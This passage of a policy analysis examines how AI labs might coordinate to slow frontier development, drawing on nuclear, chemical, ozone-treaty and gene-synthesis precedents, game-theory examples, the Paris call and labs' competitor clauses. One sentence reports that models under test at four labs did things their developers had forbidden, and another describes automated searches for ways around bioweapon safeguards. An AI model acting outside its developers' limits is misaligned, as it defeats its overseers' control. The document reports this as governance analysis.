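Investors thus became calmer about an industry whose members were not cutting pollution any faster than other firms. King and Lenox had warned that an association might protect its members by changing what people think without fixing the underlying problem. If members did have fewer accidents, investors had some reason for their confidence. But a programme that only improves an industry's image reduces the pressure to make it safer. If public trust rose after AI labs adopted a common code, that would be poor evidence that the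 code was working.

### Outside certification

The association eventually changed the programme. In 2002, the industry answered its critics by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. From 2005, every member of Responsible Care needed certification by an independent auditor.

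Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested the effect of third-party certification at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' facilities with the change at other facilities and found no statistically significant average effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Certification may also do little if auditors check whether a company has the right procedures and nobody punishes the company when those procedures fail.

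The American Chemistry Council's own *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24 percent reduction in the most serious class of process safety events, such as large leaks and fires. That is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the programme without figures for similar non-members.

King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need both impartial checks and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. INPO had both, whereas Responsible Care began without impartial checks or a regulator that enforced its codes.

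### How AI differs from both industries

The conditions that helped INPO are only partly present in AI:

| Condition | US nuclear power | US chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A few dozen operators when INPO began | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 were members in the 1990s | Three to six labs |
| Rivalry for customers | Little at first, because most utilities had local monopolies | Considerable | Intense |
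| Visibility of failure | Inspectors can enter every plant, and many faults stop production | Explosions are obvious, and firms must report toxic releases | Outsiders can test released models, but not those a lab keeps to itself |
| Insurers | A mutual insurer and a shared charge | Commercial insurers, which became more cautious after Bhopal | Limited cover and few past losses from which to set prices |
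| Regulator in reserve | The NRC can close a plant | Agencies enforce safety and pollution laws, but not the industry's codes | No US agency licenses frontier models |

It helps that there are few AI labs, but their rivalry is a serious obstacle to peer inspection. A utility engineer who inspected another utility's reactor learned little that could take customers away from it, but an engineer inspecting a rival lab might learn how to build a better model. AI labs would therefore need inspectors who work for none of them, who would be harder to find because much of the relevant expertise is inside the labs.

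Outsiders also have less information about AI. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required plants to report their chemical releases, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Labs that want others to trust a common rule could start by reporting accidents and near misses in a standard form, including those involving unreleased models.

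Insurers without ratings they trust may treat careful and careless labs alike. After Bhopal, a broker complained that underwriters were refusing to insure even chemical operations that posed no danger to the public.

A regulator in reserve is probably the most important of the five conditions. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the result. They base this partly on a comparison of two programmes, which also differed in the number of firms and the strength of competition. Even so, labs that copied INPO's private reviews without anything like the NRC behind them would lack a regulator's power to stop a company that doesn't care what its peers think.

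## Firms outside the agreement, at home and abroad

Almost every American nuclear operator joined INPO, but a frontier lab can refuse to sign an agreement, and a foreign lab may answer to a government that opposes the agreement. An outsider, meaning a firm or country that an agreement affects but that hasn't joined it, can free ride on the members' restraint and may also take their customers. Each member therefore has to consider whether it would do better outside the agreement.

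### When leaving pays

Economists call an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. When they test for this, they usually assume that if one member leaves, the rest do whatever is then best for them as a group.

In the four-firm example with a private stake of 400, each firm gets 0 if all four hold back. Suppose one leaves and speeds up. The other three expect to lose 7.3 each if they keep holding back and 16 each if they race too, so they hold back and the firm that left gains 6. A second firm can then cut its expected loss from 7.3 to 1.3 by leaving, because the last two would still hold back, expecting to lose 14.7 each instead of the 16 they would lose by racing. Neither of those two will leave, since the other would then race as well. Neither outsider will rejoin, because that would raise its expected loss from 1.3 to 7.3. The agreement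 is therefore stable with two members, which leaves half the danger in place.

With a smaller private stake, the stable agreement is larger:

| Private stake | What each firm gains if all four hold back instead of racing | Members of the stable agreement | Firms still speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 300 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 400 | 16 | 2 | 2 |

If one firm left the agreement at a stake of 100, the three remaining firms would rather race and lose 4 each than hold back and lose 4.3. The firm that left would therefore end the agreement and be worse off. At higher stakes, the remaining firms would keep holding back because they have too much to lose by racing, and a firm thinking of leaving can count on that.

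In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett modelled treaties between countries that share a pollution problem, with no outside authority to enforce them. He found that many countries would sign only if full cooperation achieved little more than each would achieve on its own. If cooperation could achieve a great deal more, only a few would sign.

The grim trigger described earlier would avoid this result only if the firms that kept their word carried out the threat. Each of them would then lose 16 in every period, compared with 7.3 if they continued without the firm that left.

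### Changing what an outsider gains

A minimum participation rule, which works like an assurance contract, protects the first firms to sign but doesn't stop any firm from leaving later. It also doesn't bring in a reluctant firm that expects the others to sign a smaller agreement without it.

Members can also refuse to trade with outsiders. Suppose an outsider loses 2.5 for each member that refuses, and members lose nothing by refusing. A firm that left the four-firm agreement would gain 6 and lose 7.5 in trade, so the full agreement is stable. But if only two firms have signed, an outsider loses only 5 in trade. Its total expected loss is 6.3, less than the 7.3 it would expect as a third member, so an agreement that starts with two members never grows. Refusing to trade therefore works best with a minimum participation rule, which lets the agreement start with enough members to make staying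 out worse than joining.

Members could instead pay the last outsider to join. When one of the four firms stays out, the other three lose a total of 22 and the outsider gains 6. If they paid it 7 to join, all four would be better off. But each firm would then want to be the one that holds out for payment. Payments are easier to justify when outsiders differ visibly from members, for example by being poorer.

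### What the Montreal Protocol did

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used all three remedies. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals in 1986.

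The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products that contained CFCs from them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing a supplier and an export market. It could avoid these trade restrictions by joining or by showing that it met the treaty's requirements.

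In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. China and India, which had wanted such help, joined in 1991 and 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009.

The protocol also became stricter as more countries joined, which Barrett's basic model would not predict. Its original terms called for halving CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

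It is hard to say how much of this the trade limits achieved. A threat that persuades nearly everyone to join is rarely carried out, which leaves few cases to study. The fund also began at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the trade limits. The problem was also easier than most. American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country cut CFCs. The country was therefore like a firm with enough of its own at stake to hold back without an agreement.

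Joining the agreement did not guarantee compliance either. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They detected the breach from air samples, but a secret AI training run would be harder to detect from a distance because it gives off nothing so easy to sample.

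### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It then spent years opposing new limits and, around 1980, scaled back its search for substitutes. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit. In early March 1988, its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, but later that month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

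One explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from the substitutes. Many companies could make CFCs cheaply, while the substitutes were expensive and required more chemical expertise. Few customers would pay for a substitute while CFCs were legal. *There's Money in the Air* (1997), by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, examines this commercial side of DuPont's strategy. The motive resembles raising rivals' costs, since a ban would hurt small producers more than a company with large laboratories.

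The prospect of new products made a ban much less costly for DuPont, but it does not explain very well why the company acted when it did. DuPont had no full range of substitutes ready to sell in 1986 and had neglected the research for several years. Large European producers could also develop replacements.

The scientific evidence fits DuPont's 1988 decision better than its first change of position, in 1986. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and on 15 March 1988 a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over populated northern regions as well. DuPont announced its decision nine days later. In 1986, however, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole, so the evidence cannot fully explain the company's change of position that year.

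The threat of American law probably explains more of that first change. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while many European producers kept selling them for that use. By 1986 a lawsuit had led the Environmental Protection Agency to set a timetable for deciding on further rules, and members of Congress soon proposed unilateral limits. DuPont could expect some restriction with or without a treaty, but a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors.

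The explanations are compatible. Law made DuPont's old position hard to keep, substitutes made the new one affordable, and the 1988 evidence made delay hard to defend. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. Frontier labs depend much more heavily on their most capable models and have no equally profitable substitute to sell if a common rule holds those models back.

### DNA made to order

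Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Researchers use this DNA to develop medicines and crops, but someone could order part of a dangerous virus. Many companies compare orders with databases of harmful sequences and check who the customer is. These companies pay for the software and for experts to examine doubtful matches, and they may lose honest customers to faster, cheaper rivals.

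Leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to apply a common standard for screening orders. The consortium itself estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. That is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but market share is a poor measure of safety here. A malicious buyer needs only one company that doesn't screen orders, and refusals by the others only delay the purchase.

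Even companies that screen can miss a dangerous order. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software could also miss toxins redesigned by AI. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Small machines that let laboratories print their own DNA create another gap, because no outside company has to see the order.

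Governments have been slow to turn the voluntary standard into law. A 2024 American framework relied on public research money instead, requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. A company that refuses to screen therefore loses a large group of customers, much as it would under a trade limit. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in a draft law that the European Parliament and member governments would have to approve.

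The Montreal Protocol could reduce damage in proportion to its membership, because each ton of CFCs not released left more of the ozone layer intact. Partial membership works less well for gene synthesis. AI could resemble either case, depending on how far the total risk is the sum of the labs' separate risks.

### How much time a lead buys

A group of leading labs can slow down for a while before outsiders catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between the two figures suggests that these estimates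 depend heavily on method.

Qian describes a similar lag in a more recent analysis, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, written after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026. Qian says that evaluations over the past year had consistently placed Chinese models months behind.

If the group leads by *L* months and moves at a fraction *g* of the outsiders' speed, the outsiders catch up after *L*/(1 − *g*) months.

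| Group's speed compared with outsiders' | Time until a three-month lead disappears | Time until a seven-month lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half | 6 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 12 months | 28 months |

A slower pace spreads the delay over a longer period but does not increase it. In every row of the last column, the group ends up seven months behind where it would have been. A seven-month lead would provide only part of the safety that Gan's common rule achieved with up to 12 extra months.

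These figures assume that outsiders keep their speed when the leaders slow down. But some may depend on the leaders for ideas, or for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, in February Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. China's Commerce Ministry later dismissed similar American claims as groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation. If outsiders moved at only half their present speed without new models to learn from, a group that stopped completely could wait 14 months instead of seven.

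The measured lag may also understate the real lag, because a leading lab can keep a stronger model unreleased. But outsiders might improve faster if the leaders' engineers or investors moved to them.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, and wants to make the lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and got no clear answer. If the fear of losing matters more than the measured gap, people can always use "get ahead first" as a reason to put off slowing down. Tighter chip controls widen the lead by slowing the outsider, but if American labs widen it by speeding up, they reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which may defeat the purpose of the lead.

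### How China answered the calls to slow down

Amodei asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese officials responded to his essay within days. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power.

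A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by accepting the treaty's rules, but chip export controls apply to China whether or not its labs slow down. The controls may lengthen the American lead, but they give Chinese labs no reason to join an agreement. To work as Montreal's limits did, the controls would have to ease for countries that accepted limits on their labs and allowed inspections. That would be risky, because nobody could easily take the chips back from a country that later broke the agreement.

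State newspapers were harsher than the ministry. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that China Daily compared the proposed coordination among American labs to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the American companies of protecting their market position and observed that they were still expanding their computing power and releasing models. The newspapers have an obvious national interest in rejecting the proposal, but they are right that a freeze at present levels would protect the leaders.

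Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that "certain nations and organizations" could use AI to find security flaws at scale and carry out complex attacks. An official safety framework published on 14 September noted a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and questioned whether people could control the technology's speed and direction. Amodei had raised the same concern two days earlier. The two sides disagree more about who would bear the burden of a slower pace, and who would be left behind, than about whether AI is risky.

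Chinese companies kept releasing models. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that they launched 16 in a single month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The count is weak evidence of a deliberate response, because developers must have started work on many of these models long before the essay appeared. A DeepSeek engineer's objection is more informative. He rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. DeepSeek and similar firms have attracted users with models that people can download and adapt, so a rule against releasing the strongest models would hurt them more than it would hurt labs that sell access to closed ones.

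In early December, senior Chinese AI figures repeated the refusal at a forum in Hong Kong. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government, saying that "development is paramount". Gao would nonetheless restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and the market should determine the pace of development. He also wanted compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. Amodei's later proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so a narrow rule on self-modifying systems might be easier to negotiate than a general slowdown, though neither Gao nor Gong was speaking for a company that would have to obey it.

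After a summit in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The status of both was unclear by early December, and the officials expected to follow up did not appear to have met about AI at a November summit in Shenzhen. Gong wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an accident and which accidents labs must report. That would be a modest but useful start for firms. It would not stop any labs from speeding up, but those in both countries could learn from failures that their rivals would otherwise hide.

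### The Paris call

France tried to bring companies and governments together in one agreement. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting of about 50 participants, mostly by video. It ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security, which six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies among the signers: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed.

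The fullest account of the terms is in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a statement from the French presidency. Companies that develop advanced models promised to

- publish their models' known capabilities, limitations and risks
- let qualified independent experts test the models
- set up ways to interrupt a model's operation
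- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments, developers and researchers also agreed to build a common testing framework that would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control over AI. They would share results in a public repository when it is safe to publish them, and improve early warnings of serious incidents. Governments plan to give whistleblowers secure channels and have promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

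BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. No Chinese company is among the ten. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan, the president of Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but their countries did not sign. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, adds that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, which makes many of its members' rules on technology.

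Countries that attended without signing the call could still sign it, since it remains open. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges but stressed that countries might monitor models in different ways. Britain plans to give AI a prominent place when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

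The Paris call is fairly broad but shallow. It doesn't limit how fast a lab may develop AI, and the French statement gives no timetable or penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep its terms while competing with Google at full speed, which probably made it easier for them to sign. It could still matter if independent experts get enough access to find dangerous capabilities before release, or if warnings reach other labs in time to prevent a second accident.

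The call also gives outsiders little reason to join. They can read the public test results without signing, and they lose no customers by staying away. The six governments could change this by buying AI only from companies that accept the tests, much as the 2024 American framework directed research money towards DNA companies that screen. Six mostly small markets might not persuade Google or Meta, but the pressure would grow if Britain, Japan and the European Union adopted the same condition.

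## What AI firms promised in writing and what they kept

The Paris call follows several earlier agreements in which AI companies promised to test their models and disclose the risks. The agreements from 2023, 2024 and 2025 are old enough for outsiders to check what the companies did afterwards. The leading labs have also published safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Anyone can compare successive versions of a framework and see whether a lab's promise depends on what its rivals do.

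### Three joint agreements

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. Nine more companies joined over the following year, but xAI did not. The companies promised to look for dangers before releasing a model, publish its abilities and limits, let outsiders report flaws, and develop ways to label AI-generated content. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

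At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. The signers included xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

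The Seoul promise to stop has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can define an intolerable risk by comparison with what other companies' models already make possible.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives signers an accepted way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Signers that develop the most capable models agree to assess severe risks, secure the models' weights and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

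### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the wording of the commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, while the average was 54 percent (52 percent in an earlier version of the study). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of them scoring zero.

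The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute at New York University, also wrote to the companies. In December 2024 it gave them about four weeks to describe their progress on the White House promises and on a separate agreement about elections. A letter can reveal work that a company has not published, but it relies on the company's own account.

The promises may have had some value even when companies only partly kept them. People who spoke to Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the commitments a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass a law and policymakers could see early versions of possible rules. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on the labs' own frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

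Compliance with the Seoul commitments was also incomplete. By the end of 2025, the testing organisation METR had counted 12 of the 20 signers with published frameworks. The 12 included all the leading American labs. xAI issued only a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would update the policy within three months, but did not publish the final version until August 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the most regular review. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and a panel of academics and governance experts assigns the grades. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the panel graded nine companies in six categories. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists the categories as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

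| Company | Result in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | First, C+ |
| OpenAI | Second, C |
| Google DeepMind | Third, C |
| Meta | Fourth, up from sixth |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Seventh, down from fourth, with a failing grade |
| DeepSeek | Failing grade |
| Mistral | Last, with a failing grade |

Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the reviewers also found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The same four companies had banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

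### The limits of scoring documents

A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. This ambiguity matters most for the protection of model weights, because a detailed account of a lab's defences would help a thief. Some of the 11 companies with a zero may have had good security that they did not disclose. Surveys only partly solve the problem, since five of the eight companies in the index's previous edition answered the reviewers' questions (Fortune, 2025).

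A high score can also mislead, because a company may publish a sensible policy and fail to follow it. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which hold the top four places in the index, have all reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* (Tahiti Infos). A lab that looks for such incidents and reports them will appear to have more of them, so these reports do not show that the four companies are the least safe.

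A score can also leave out timing. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a first safety report about three weeks later. A reviewer who checked in May would have found the report, but people had already been using the model without it.

Averages also hide which promise a company broke. If all indicators count equally, a company that meets 29 of 30 scores 97 percent, even if the one it fails is about holding back a dangerous model. Anthropic likewise came first in the edition of the index whose reviewers criticised it for weakening its commitment to pause. The grades help compare how much companies disclose and how well they organise their safety work, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what one particular promise requires.

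### Does the promise hold whatever rivals do?

The frameworks of five leading American labs give different answers.

| Lab and version | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It keeps to a basic plan, but promises to delay for stricter standards only if it has a clear lead or its competitors meet those standards too |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax its requirements, on four conditions |
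| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | It asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the danger it counts can fall when a rival releases a similar model |
| xAI, August 2025 | Its numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, do not move with rivals' conduct |

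xAI's limit is the firmest on paper, although xAI chooses the questions and can rewrite the limit. The lab with the least conditional wording in the table also has a failing grade in the index, so the wording of a promise is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes safety.

Labs revise these documents often, so the dates matter. Google DeepMind issued a new version in September 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first drew up largely in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

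OpenAI's competitor clause, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "may adjust our requirements". In its announcement, OpenAI promised that it would first

- confirm that the risk had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment in public
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
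- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the whole document was not much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The post also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to models at Critical, its highest level of danger. By August 2026, OpenAI thought one of its models, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

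### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

The thresholds affected how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one, it released the model with stronger protections against theft and against help with chemical and biological weapons. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft of the weights by sophisticated employees. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not warrant protection against such people. That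 may be true, but rivals will find a promise less reassuring if the firm that made it can weaken it shortly before it applies.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely, as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. For AI that could automate the work of its own researchers, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even the most powerful states could not steal the model and misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, monitor all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments".

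Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals. In February 2026, for example, it planned to build, by January 2027, a method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that would match or beat the outsiders it pays for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings on its biological weapons safeguards. A modest goal with a date is easier to keep and to check than a promise to stop, but it does not limit how fast the lab develops new models.

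### The reasons for the change and the objections

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred a flexible policy to one that bound the company in advance.

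The four-firm example supports part of this argument. When three firms race, the fourth loses 6 by holding back, but its restraint removes one percentage point of risk, which is worth 1,000 to the outside world. A pause would make the world less safe, as Anthropic feared, only if the careful lab's absence raised the combined risk from the other three by more than one point. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint reduced the danger even though its rivals kept racing, but the model omits any influence the careful lab might have on the others' safety practices.

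Anthropic believes it has a great deal of influence on other AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is his own impression, and nobody has measured how much this pressure reduces risk. Amodei concedes that a company can exert it without being in the lead, although less strongly. If Anthropic paused, it would therefore lose some of its influence but probably not all of it, at least at first.

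In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that by racing to the front, Anthropic encourages other labs both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are moving fast, because a lab with no close rivals usually has little to lose by pausing. Anthropic promised restraint for a difficult situation, then withdrew the promise before that situation arose because it expected restraint to hurt the company. Rivals would expect such a withdrawal under Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency.

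A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's pledge already allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. The February revision expanded this exception and made it the basis of the policy.

### Anthropic's new conditional promises

Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have helped developers achieve in one year the AI progress that would otherwise take two.

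If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A lab with a seven-month lead might therefore wait only a few months, even if it has not solved the safety problem by then.

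If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this case, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is what a dangerous race would look like. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described Anthropic's steps that month as voluntary and unilateral. The company held back even though it no longer had a written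 pledge, but rivals could not have counted on the pause, and Anthropic can end it when it likes.

### An escape or an honest condition

Critics can fairly call a competitor clause a loophole. Some rival will nearly always be less careful, so a lab that wants to relax its safeguards can usually find a justification. A promise with such a clause is then of little value to the public, because the lab can abandon it under the competitive pressure it was supposed to resist.

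But in a repeated game, firms have good reason to make their promises conditional. A firm that promised to hold back whatever its rivals did would give up the threat of racing them, which helps deter them from cheating. In an assurance game, a promise to hold back only if the others do is also more believable than an unconditional one. On this view, Anthropic replaced a pledge it might well have broken with one it has more reason to keep.

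Which view is right depends on what a lab must do when it is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI's clause requires restraint by default. If two labs both followed that clause, neither could relax its safeguards first, so both would keep them in place. Under Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors, a lab is free to go ahead by default. If two labs both had that commitment, each could develop a highly capable model without adequate safeguards and correctly point out that the other had not shown its own model to be safe. Both would have kept their promises, setting aside whatever basic plan each had adopted.

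Anthropic also needs evidence about all the relevant competitors. Suppose there are four, all of them careful, and for each one Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence that it is safe. If these chances are independent, Anthropic has only a 41 percent chance of getting that evidence for all four.

OpenAI's rule that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is a real limit, but it works badly when several labs apply it separately. In the four-firm example, suppose one reckless firm has created one percentage point of risk. If each of the other three decides that adding one more point is too little to matter and relaxes its safety requirements, the total rises to four points. As long as nobody knows how far real labs' risks add up, each lab has an incentive to assume its own contribution is small.

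### What would make a clause credible

A competitor clause could sustain cooperation if rivals knew what would trigger it, had time to respond, and did not have to rely on the judgement of the lab that stood to gain from invoking it.

| Requirement | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that outsiders can verify | Partly: they can see that a rival has released a model, but not all of its safeguards | No: Anthropic decides whether it has a "significant lead" or "strong evidence" |
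| Notice before safeguards change | A public acknowledgement, with no fixed notice period | An explanation in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months |
| An outside judge | None | Its board and a trust must approve some decisions, and outside reviewers can criticise but not veto them |

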